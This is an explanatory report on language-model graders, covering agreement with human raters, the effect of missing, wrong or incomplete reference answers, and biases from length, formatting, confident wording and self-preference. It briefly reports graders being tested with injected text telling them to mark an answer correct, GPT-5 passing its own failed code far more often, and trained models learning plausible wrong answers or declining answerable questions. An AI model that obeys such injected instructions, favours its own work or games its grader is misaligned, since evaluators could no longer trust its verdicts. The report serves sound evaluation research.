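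The order probably matters less for reasoning models, which work through a problem in a separate text before they reply, so even a score at the start of the reply comes after some reasoning. This may partly explain why the order made less difference to gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, in training. For a small grader without this step, the results favour asking for the score first, and for feedback afterwards only if someone will read it.

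Asking the model for feedback before the score can also reduce the benefit of averaging over score probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes paired prompts for a 1-to-9 score, one asking for a short explanation first and one asking for only the score. Once the model has written an explanation supporting a 7, it is likely to put most of the probability on 7, so the average will be close to the most likely score.

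### How closely do graders agree with people?

On short factual answers, good language model graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash as a grader on 400 answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Two people labelled each answer without seeing the grader's verdict. The grader agreed with one person on 98.8% of answers (kappa 0.97) and with the other on 96.2% (kappa 0.93), while the two people agreed with each other on 97.5% (kappa 0.95). Half of the answers came from Gemini-2.5-Flash itself and half from GPT-4o. Agreement was equally high for both, so there was no sign that the grader favoured its own answers.

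The sample had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which raises kappa. On a test where 95% of answers are correct, a similarly accurate grader would have a kappa of about 0.78.

The SimpleQA grader shows the same effect in its rejections. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its verdicts, 100 of each kind, and disagreed with only two. They also had it grade 1,000 answers from a human annotator who was nearly always right. It rejected 56, 15 of them by mistake. Its sensitivity was over 98% if every answer it accepted was correct, yet more than a quarter of its rejections were wrong because there were so few wrong answers to reject.

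Agreement is much lower for students' explanations. Deng and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-72B to grade answers from SciEntsBank, a collection of school science questions. Agreement fell as they added labels, but even the two-label kappa of 0.51 is far below that of Chauhan and colleagues. The number of labels therefore can't fully explain the gap. The two studies also used different models, and a student's partly formed explanation is harder to judge than a name or a number. With five labels, Qwen was generally more lenient than the human graders. It often confused "correct" with "partially correct" and gave many irrelevant answers partial credit.

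Deng and colleagues also tried grading each answer ten times and keeping the verdict only if enough of the runs agreed. The remaining answers would go to a person. Raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% had these effects:

| Labels | Answers the model still graded | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.2% → 85.6% | 77.4% → 81.1% |
| Five | 92.8% → 54.0% | 59.3% → 64.1% |

With five labels, the strictest setting sent almost half of the answers to a person, and more than a third of the remaining verdicts were still wrong. Most of the grader's errors were therefore consistent from run to run, so repeating the call could not reveal them.

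When Deng and colleagues tried to trick the same grader by replacing students' answers with fixed texts, such as "Solution" or an instruction to mark the answer correct, it rejected over 90% of them. In some of the cases where it accepted the text, it seems to have filled in the missing explanation from the reference. Swapping words for synonyms reduced its agreement with the human labels more than typing errors did, but some of the swaps changed the answer's meaning, so the grader was right to change its verdict in those cases.

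For scores on a scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which counts large differences between scores as greater disagreement than small ones. The table shows results from three studies. The programming-course study compared its grader with one subject expert on 100 answers. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, rated up to 1,200 texts from models steered towards a given concept and compared their ratings with those of OLMo2-32B. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) compared GPT-5 with one human rater, the paper's author, on 144 answers.

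| Study | Criterion | Scale | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming course | Teaching points covered | 0–5 | 55% | 0.66 |
| Macocco and colleagues | Concept present | 0–2 | 84% | 0.78 |
| Macocco and colleagues | Fluency | 0–2 | 85% | 0.62 |
| Macocco and colleagues | Instruction followed | 0–2 | 69% | 0.46 |
| *Progressive Disclosure* | Correctness | 0–2 | 85% | 0.30 |
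| *Progressive Disclosure* | Completeness | 0–2 | 81% | 0.56 |
| *Progressive Disclosure* | Padding | 0–2 | 49% | 0.13 |

The programming grader rarely matched the expert's score exactly but was within one point of it 92% of the time, which is why its kappa is higher than its exact agreement might suggest. GPT-5 matched the human on correctness in 85% of cases, but its kappa was only 0.30, as expected when nearly all answers get the same score. The last study weights near misses differently from the other two, so small differences between the kappas mean little.

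Some of the disagreement comes from the rubric. On whether a text followed its instruction, Macocco and colleagues found 176 cases in which people gave a 1 and the grader gave a 2. Many resembled a reply to "Explain a belief" that defined the word "belief" instead of explaining a particular one. The grader treated this as following the instruction, but the people did not. Once they accounted for these cases, agreement was close to that for the other criteria. A clearer rubric could have settled in advance whether such replies count, as it could for D.

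*Analysis of instruction-based LLMs' capabilities to score and judge text-input problems* (Ramirez-Garcia, de-Fitero-Dominguez and colleagues, 2025) compared five grading set-ups on 110 computer-science answers from university students. It used Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and JudgeLM, a model trained for grading, and compared their scores with a human evaluator's.

| Set-up | What the grader used | Result |
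|---|---|---|
| Reference-aided | The question and a correct answer | Closest to the human scores |
| No reference | The question without a correct answer | Lacked information needed to assess the answers |
| Additive | Separate small criteria | Poor on concise answers |
| Adaptive | Criteria generated for each question | Poor on concise answers |
| JudgeLM | That model's own scoring prompt | Poor, because of the model's limitations |

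The reference-aided set-up had a median absolute deviation of 0.945 from the human scores and a root mean square error of 1.214, the lowest of the five on both measures. Guerra and colleagues also found that showing graders the correct answer helped. Their graders gave answers known to be correct a 4 or 5 in 97.5% of cases when they were shown the correct answer, and in 73.3% when they weren't.

The poor results for separate criteria come from small models and a small sample, so they don't rule out the method for current graders. They still suggest testing a points list on terse answers like A before relying on it, since a short answer can be correct without stating every point.

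## What happens when the reference is missing, wrong or incomplete?

Language-model graders are more accurate when the prompt contains a correct answer, but experts have to write those answers, and many evaluations do without them. Some references contain mistakes, and many leave out answers that a fair grader would accept.

### Grading without a reference

A grader without a reference must work out the answer itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when it can't. Financial analysts wrote 160 questions on business and finance, each with a worked answer, and spent about an hour on each pair. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark for chatbots. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people judged each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers that received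 no clear verdict.

Five of the models, all from 2024, also served as graders, so these results come from graders much weaker than today's. Each model graded with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts (Cohen's kappa), split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly.

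| Reference in the prompt | All questions | GPT-4o had answered correctly | GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Expert's answer | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The share of correct answers differs between the two groups of questions, so the first column isn't an average of the other two. The margins in the last column are wide, at about 0.14 either way, but much smaller than the gap between 0.16 and 0.81. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, its verdicts were close to chance unless it had the expert's answer. Its own answer didn't help on these questions because it was wrong.

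The pattern was the same when GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer out of a pair. With its own answer as the reference, kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had not. Using the expert's answer instead raised kappa on the questions it had missed to 0.83. With expert references, even the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people better (0.63) than GPT-4o did without them (0.47).

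Krumdick and colleagues also asked whether the reference had to come from a person. They used all five graders to compare several kinds of reference on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's answer, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

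The margins for the top two rows overlap, so a checked answer from a model may serve nearly as well as one an expert wrote from scratch, and checking usually takes less work than writing. However, graders were already more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, and using their own text as the reference strengthened this bias.

The study's design favors the expert references, because the human graders used the same references and were told to treat them as correct. This builds in some agreement between them and any grader given those references. But it can't explain the collapse in agreement on questions that GPT-4o got wrong, because the human graders used the references on every question.

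### Does a stronger grader still need a reference?

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, ran a similar test on Claude Opus 5.5, a current model. The model graded 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of one class of device. A database of 45,441 device records gives the exact answer to each question, so the correct verdicts didn't depend on opinion. Of the answers graded, 20.4% were correct.

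| Shown to Claude Opus 5.5 | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Material the answering system had retrieved | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Question and answer only | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |

The retrieved material hardly helped. It was mostly passages from papers, eight at most, which is too few to confirm a median taken over hundreds of devices.

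The grader had most trouble with a system that answered by querying the database. Without a reference, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers. Showing the grader the queries and their results cut this to 26.0%, because it could then spot some faulty queries, such as one that calculated a mean instead of a median. With the reference, it accepted 0.8%. Two small graders, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, did much worse. Without references, both ranked first a system that answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time.

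These questions are an extreme case, since no model could have memorised the statistics they ask for. A current model would need a reference far less for the question about undoing a Git commit, because thousands of web pages explain the answer. Like the 2024 graders, Opus 5.5 can be trusted to grade without a reference only if it can answer the question itself.

Graders without references can be too generous or too strict. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports experiments in three languages in which graders tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding the reference flipped up to 85% of the verdicts in the most affected setting, and a comparison with human labels on a subset generally supported the changes. Opus 5.5 had the opposite tendency on the solar-cell questions, where it rejected almost a third of the correct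 answers and accepted about a ninth of the wrong ones. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of a grader's errors on a sample of answers that do have references, as Kranti and Vajjala also recommend.

### Substitutes for a missing reference

An easy substitute for a reference is to have the grader write its own answer before it grades. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that a grader that sees only the candidate answer judges how plausible it is, and that models trained on those verdicts learn to write plausible wrong answers. Making the grader commit to its own answer first cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%.

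That figure doesn't count correct answers that a grader rejects. A grader that compares candidates with its own answer uses that answer as the reference, and GPT-4o's results show that grading suffers when that answer is wrong. The method suits questions the grader usually gets right, or tasks where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

Having several graders vote would still leave many errors, because graders without references tend to fail on the same answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found this pattern when comparing four such graders. When one grader rejected a correct answer, most of the others also rejected it in 61% to 88% of cases, compared with 16% to 36% when that grader accepted a correct answer.

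The same paper tested stricter graders as a source of reward in training. At the default setting, the trained models were rewarded for 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions. A much stricter setting reduced this to about one, but the models then declined to answer 20 to 44 of every 100 new questions even though they could have answered them correctly.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let the grader abstain. The grader first uses its own knowledge and keeps the verdict if its confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise it searches the web and grades again, abstaining if its confidence doesn't pass a second threshold. The researchers set both thresholds on labelled examples to keep the error rate below a chosen target. On general-knowledge questions, the method met its target and gave verdicts on more answers than grading from knowledge or search alone.

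This is the most sensible of these substitutes for factual questions, because it passes doubtful answers to a person instead of mixing them in with the other verdicts. It still needs some labelled examples, and searching works only when a page states the answer, which no page would for the solar-cell medians.

### When the reference is wrong

Wrong references can be common when nobody has checked them. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 they used and found 15 (37.5%) faulty. Some gave a wrong answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. That rate is for one early model on difficult problems, and a current model would make fewer such mistakes.

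A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. In the comparison above, references that people had edited to be wrong lowered kappa from 0.46 to 0.21, mainly because graders rejected correct answers that differed from them. Graders sometimes didn't follow these references, mostly by accident, as when a grader wrote that an answer agreed with the reference when it didn't. In a few cases, the grader recognized that the reference was wrong and passed the correct answer.

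Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied this second behaviour on purpose. They took questions from four datasets and gave each a false reference alongside the true one. They also had a model write two candidate answers, one stating the true answer and the other the false one. For the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the true reference is Shere Khan and the false one is Bing Russell. The grader's instructions are to compare the candidate with the reference, which settles the right verdict for all four pairings:

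| Reference | Candidate | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

Accuracy with the true reference is the average of the top two rows, and accuracy with the false reference is the average of the bottom two. "Bing Russell" is a random swap, which means the researchers took another person's name from the same dataset. They also tested plausible swaps, for which GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. In one of these, the true reference was that Iceland is made up of volcanoes, and GPT-5 changed volcanoes to glaciers.

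Thirteen models graded the pairings with OpenAI's SimpleQA prompt. GPT-4o did worst on SciQ, a set of science questions, where random swaps lowered its accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. It was marking almost everything incorrect rather than guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The table shows how seven of the graders did on SciQ with random swaps.

| Grader | Accuracy with the true reference | False reference: accepts the matching answer | False reference: rejects the true answer |
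|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 98.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 94.4% | 74.6% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't solve the problem, and they call it a fundamental limitation of current graders. Their results support this only if "capable" means "large", and only for models that don't reason before replying. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the loss on SciQ grew with size, from 42 points at 7 billion parameters to 49 at 32 billion and 58 at 72 billion.

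GPT-5, the strongest grader tested and no longer a recent model, largely avoided this problem. It lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight tests (four datasets, two kinds of swap). The two versions of Qwen-3-30B allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same size. The version that reasons first lost about 14 points, while the other lost 49. Size also helped among the models that reason first, since the 4-billion-parameter version lost 40 points.

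Prompting an older model to reason doesn't have the same effect as training it to reason. When GPT-4o was told to reason step by step, its loss on SciQ with random swaps rose from 49 to 66 points, because it used the reasoning to explain why the reference was false. Telling it to rely only on the reference lowered the loss to 34 points.

The table also shows a failure that isn't visible in the overall accuracies. When the reference was false, the thinking version of Qwen-3-4B accepted the false answer that matched it, as instructed, but usually accepted the true answer too. It would therefore be too lenient on a benchmark with faulty references, while GPT-4o would be too severe.

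Random swaps overstate the practical risk because few real references contain errors as implausible as naming an American actor as Mowgli's enemy. Plausible swaps are more like real mistakes. With those, GPT-4o lost 22 points on SciQ and 8 to 13 on the other three datasets, while GPT-5 lost at most 1.3.

Whether a grader follows a wrong reference or overrules it seems to depend on the grader's own knowledge. When Lee and colleagues used the grader's own wrong answer to a question as the false reference, the loss almost disappeared. The loss was also larger when the false reference named a famous person, and smaller on questions whose answers change quickly. These results suggest that a grader is least likely to catch a mistake in the reference on questions it can't answer itself, which is where the developer depends on the reference most. But even on questions that the grader had answered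 correctly, wrong references lowered kappa from 0.56 to 0.22 in the comparison by Krumdick and colleagues.

### Should a grader follow a reference that looks wrong?

Lee and colleagues think that a grader should always follow the reference. Facts change after a model's training ends and differ between regions, some tests deliberately use counterfactual answers, and a company may have a procedure that is correct only for its own product. Anyone can also read a reference and correct it, whereas a grader that overrules references applies an unwritten standard that may change when the developer switches to another model.

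The Git question illustrates the case against always following the reference. Suppose the reference writer had typed `--hard` instead of `--soft`. A grader that followed the reference would then pass candidate C, which deletes the reader's work, and fail A and B, while a grader that overruled it would get all three right.

The best policy is to ask the grader for two outputs, a verdict that follows the reference and a separate flag when the reference looks wrong. Krumdick and colleagues told their human annotators to grade as if the reference were correct and to record any error in the notes. A person can then check the flagged references, correct the bad ones and run the grader again. In reinforcement learning there may be no time for that, but the developer can leave flagged questions out of training. A model may not apply the rule as well as people do, and it can't flag a mistake that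 it would have made itself.

### When the reference is incomplete

A true reference can still cause correct answers to be rejected if it lists only some of them. Feng and colleagues found that exact match misses 42% of correct answers, and looked into why. Some of the missed answers were paraphrases, and others exposed faults in the references. Of the 52 questions they audited, 38 had acceptable reference lists, 11 had partly wrong lists and 3 remained unresolved.

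A language model recognises paraphrases, but it cannot tell from the reference list alone that an answer missing from the list is also correct. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that a dataset labelled wrong but people judged correct after looking up the facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, graders given only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while graders given retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

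*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference improves grading when a question has a single acceptable answer and worsens it when many different answers are acceptable. On 500 pairs of questions and answers, a grader's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference's advantage came from the fact that the correct answers in that test repeated it. With summaries, where many different texts can be equally good, a reference summary led the grader to fault correct sentences more often. The evidence for that harm is weaker, because the increase was barely statistically significant under one of two scoring methods and not significant under the other.

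### How missing answers changed a choice between confidence rules

Gaps in the references can also mislead developers who use the grades to make decisions. Some systems output a probability that each answer is right, and the application shows only answers whose probability is above a threshold. These probabilities are often too high or too low, so developers use graded answers to fit corrections. They then keep the correction with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

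Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to make this choice and tested the result on 141 new answers. The chosen rules beat the uncorrected probabilities by 0.239 when exact match was used to grade those answers, but were worse by 0.103 when human labels were used.

One answer shows how this happens. It was correct but worded differently from the reference, so exact match labelled it 0. The uncorrected probability was 1.00 and a corrected one was 0.72. With the label 0, the squared errors are 1.00 and 0.52, and the correction looks better by 0.48. With the true label 1, they are 0 and 0.08, and the correction is worse by 0.08. This one grading mistake therefore moved the comparison by 0.56 in favour of the correction. In general, for two rules that give an answer the probabilities p and q, a grader's label s and the true label y, the answer shifts the comparison by

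−2 × (p − q) × (s − y)

where a negative result favours the rule that gave p. If the two rules agree on an answer, a mistake in grading it has no effect. Exact match only ever erred by rejecting correct answers, so each of its mistakes favoured whichever rule was less confident, and the mistakes added up.

At a threshold of 0.8, the rules chosen this way showed 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than the uncorrected probabilities, and held back only 7.8 more wrong ones. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on new questions, the disadvantage measured by human labels shrank from 0.103 to 0.017, which could be chance. The arithmetic holds for any grader, but it is uncertain how often it reverses a real decision.

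### Checking an answer against independent evidence

Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that looks for evidence when the references don't settle the matter. It works in these steps:

1. A language model reads the question, without the candidate answer, and writes up to three search queries for Wikipedia.
2. From the passages found, it writes a short note of the facts that answer the question, or records that the passages don't settle it.
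3. The grading model reads the question, references, note and candidate, and fills in a form with fixed choices. They cover whether the candidate commits to one answer, how that answer relates to the references, whether the note supports it, whether the model's own knowledge does, and whether the candidate says something false about what the question asks.
4. A program turns the choices into a score.

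Keeping the candidate out of the search matters, because a search for a wrong answer can turn up text that seems to support it.

An answer that matches a reference gets 1 whatever the note contains. If it doesn't match, support from the note also earns 1 and a contradiction earns 0. If the answer is simply different from the references and the note doesn't settle the question, the model's own knowledge decides, with 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for incorrect. A false statement about what the question asks multiplies the result by 0.25. The grading model also estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and the final score is

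score = 0.9 × form score + 0.1 × estimated probability

The researchers finalised this design, then compared it with eight other graders on 998 answers from EVOUNA, a collection of five systems' answers to general-knowledge questions. People labelled 400 of these answers by looking up the facts without seeing the references, and judged 384 clearly correct or incorrect. Balanced error is the average of the credit a grader gives to wrong answers and the credit it withholds from correct ones.

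| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 |
| Reference appears in the answer | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 |
| Language model, five levels | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| Language model, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
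| Language model, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm outperforms the other language-model graders only because it rejects fewer correct answers. For the question about the largest city in Ohio, the references still listed Cleveland, but the note led FactForm to accept the correct answer, Columbus. Another reference placed the character Dame Edna Everage in Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and FactForm accepted "Melbourne". The correct-or-incorrect grader rejected both answers.

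About 30% of the answers labeled wrong in EVOUNA were factually correct, and FactForm did better on these than the plain correct-or-incorrect grader. The plain grader did better on answers labeled correct, with a balanced error of 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244. A developer with complete, current references would gain little from FactForm and would pay about four times as much per answer.

The retrieved evidence also accounts for less of the improvement than one would expect from the design. Without the note, FactForm's balanced error was 0.087, still well below 0.112. Much of the gain therefore came from a form that lets the model use its own knowledge when the references are insufficient. The other three language-model graders were told not to use their own knowledge.

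Some of FactForm's remaining errors come from the note. A gale is force 8 on the Beaufort scale, but a loosely worded note gave gales as forces 8 and 9, so FactForm accepted the answer "9". Others come from reading too literally. When asked which team is nicknamed the Black Caps, one system answered "New Zealand Cricket". FactForm rejected this because the references name the national cricket team.

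FactForm's lead in accuracy may not hold for stronger grading models. The results above use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.071, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for the three plain language-model graders, on the 285 answers that all four graders scored. This difference is small enough to be chance.

### What an incomplete reference does to candidate D

Candidate D, `git reset HEAD~1`, keeps the changes, as the question asks, but leaves them unstaged, while the reference keeps them staged. A grader that is given only the reference has a reason to fail D, because its command and result both differ from the reference's.

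On FactForm's form, D would probably count as different from the reference, so its grade would depend on the note. Wikipedia is unlikely to explain what `git reset` does without a flag, so the model would have to rely on its own knowledge. If the model marked D correct and put the probability of acceptance at 0.9, D would score 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.77. A search of Git's manual should find that the default mode doesn't change the files. With that support, D would score 0.99. C would score close to 0 because the same manual page contradicts it.

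The note can also be incomplete. If it mentioned only `--soft`, the grader might decide that it contradicts D. FactForm's instructions reduce this risk by asking for every acceptable answer that the passages support. A person who knows Git can fix the problem by adding D's command to the reference or cutting the words about staging. That takes a minute for one question with two good commands, but it is much harder when a goal has many valid procedures, each with several steps.

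## Which qualities besides correctness raise or lower the score?

Even with a complete and correct reference, a grader can give different scores to two answers that say the same thing. Length, formatting, confident wording and similarity to the grader's own writing can all affect the score, as can plausible reasoning that ends in an error. The best evidence comes from experiments that hold the content fixed and change one quality at a time.

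### Length and formatting

Extra length can raise a score because detail looks like completeness and gives the grader more text in which to find a required point. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews research from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 preferred longer answers to shorter ones of similar quality. One analysis it covers found that longer answers won mainly because they contained more information.

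In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested later graders on pairs of answers with the same content. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In other pairs, one answer was plain prose and the other used Markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type. A fair grader would call every pair a tie. The table shows how often each grader chose the longer or Markdown answer, minus how often it chose the other one.

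| Grader | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting had a larger effect than length for four of the five graders. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, every grader except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time, so readability doesn't explain the effect.

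The effect of length differed between models, and Claude favored the shorter answer by a margin of only six pairs. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer left out real content, and all five graders chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude could therefore distinguish useful length from padding.

These graders compared two answers without a reference, so a slight preference was enough to determine which answer they chose. A reference should reduce both effects when the grader judges only correctness, because the two versions contain the same answer. Length can still matter, and sometimes it lowers the score, as it did with the original SimpleQA grader. A preference for headings or detail can affect a 1-to-5 rating of overall quality much more than a verdict on correctness.

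### Confident wording and cited authority

A confident tone or a citation can make a wrong answer look well founded. In one example from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the question is what happens if a phone keeps charging past 100%. The correct answer is a plain sentence saying that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cites a 2021 paper to say that the phone dies. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both language models and people.

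*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidates more assertive and measured how much the verdict changed. With an ordinary prompt, the assertive wording raised the probability of the outcome it favoured by 0.04 to 0.11. That is enough to decide a close comparison but would rarely overturn a clear one.

When the prompt includes a reference answer, hedging affects the score more than expressing confidence does. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure" to answers from EVOUNA that people had already marked. Each grader then compared the answers with the reference. The table shows the share of GPT-4's answers that two of the graders accepted.

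| Grader | People's verdict | No added phrase | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Correct | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Incorrect | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | Correct | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | Incorrect | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

Confident phrases didn't help wrong answers. Confident and hedging phrases both made rejection more likely, and hedging halved the number of correct answers that the small grader accepted. The larger grader lost only three points. People who judged the same material went by its content.

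The graders may have read some of the hedges as refusals, for example when an answer began by saying it couldn't be definitive and then gave a name. A rule that an answer counts if it commits to one option, however cautiously, would settle such cases. The graders in this test are old models, and the effect was much smaller in larger ones, so a current model with a reference probably loses little accuracy on hedged answers.

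### Likeness to the grader's own writing

Model graders often favour their own answers and those from models in the same family. A language model assigns high probability to text like its own, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests that a grader in effect treats probable text as good text.

Some of a model's preference for its own answers is justified, since a strong model often writes the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of the preference matched real differences in quality. The preference was harmful mainly on questions that the grader had answered wrongly.

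In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) looked only at cases where a grader passed an output that should have failed. Twelve models graded their own and one another's outputs against requirements that a program could check, either instructions such as "no commas" or tests that code had to pass. On the instructions, only two graders favoured themselves by a statistically significant amount. On the code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8.

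The figure for GPT-5 could reflect problem difficulty rather than favouritism, because a model's own failures come from problems it couldn't solve, and graders tend to misjudge answers to such problems. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands. However, they measured difficulty across all twelve graders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the problems that GPT-5 finds hard.

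Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a more direct control. They took questions on which the grader's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse. If the grader votes for the replacement just as often, it is bad at the question and isn't favouring itself. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 37.6%, only 4.9 points more than it gave the replacements. Gemma-2-9B gave its own an average of 43.5%, which was 22.9 points more than it gave the replacements. About half of the earlier results they re-examined lost statistical significance.

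The score is too high under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which one is right. If the grader fails because it can't answer the question, a reference should help. Graders given a reference or a list of required points have shown little self-preference on factual material, as in the study by Chauhan and colleagues.

Self-preference returns when the criteria leave room for judgment. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 more than a panel of five graders did, after an adjustment for its general leniency. For the small Gemma 3 4B, the gap was almost 11 points. Criteria about communication were more prone to this bias than criteria about accuracy.

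### Plausible reasoning that ends in error

A grader can also give too much credit to an answer that takes a sensible approach but makes an error along the way. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 expert-marked high-school exam answers to 14 mathematics problems. Four language models marked the same answers, with the reference solution and a step-by-step rubric in the prompt.

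| Grader | Same mark as the expert | Off by two points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

A second person re-marked 50 of the answers, gave the same mark as the expert on 82% of them, and never differed by two points. The rubric was therefore clear enough for people to follow.

These figures don't show whether the scores were too high or too low, but Mao and colleagues describe four large disagreements in detail, and in all of them Gemini 3 Pro gave too many points. One student replaced 2 sin x cos x, which equals sin 2x, with 2 sin 2x and did the rest of the question with the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini labelled the substitution a "Major Error" but gave 11, because the later steps followed logically from it. Another student checked a pattern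 on a few terms without proving it and then made a mistake in a sum. Gemini identified both faults but gave 10, where the expert gave 5. A third student skipped required steps but found the correct area of a triangle. Gemini treated the missing work as done because the result was right, and gave the full 14 points, where the expert gave 9.

In the first two cases the grader found the error but took off too little for it. The mark of 11 was wrong for this exam, but it isn't absurd in itself, since some exams award follow-through marks (credit for correct work that builds on an earlier mistake).

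Untidy presentation explains little of the problem. When the researchers rewrote 72 badly marked answers in a standard format, the marks for 88.9% of them were still off by two points or more. Answers written by language models were easier to mark, and Gemini's marks were off by that much on 12.8% of them. That figure is more relevant to grading a chatbot, though it still means a serious error on about one answer in eight.

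Marking required points separately doesn't remove the leniency. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents *HumorBench*, a benchmark in which models explain the jokes in cartoon captions. An explanation must contain one to three points, such as the double meaning of "weasel" in a caption about a politician, and GPT-4o checks each point. In a comparison with 300 human judgments, GPT-4o accepted 14.8% of the explanations that people judged wrong and rejected 6.5% of those they judged right.

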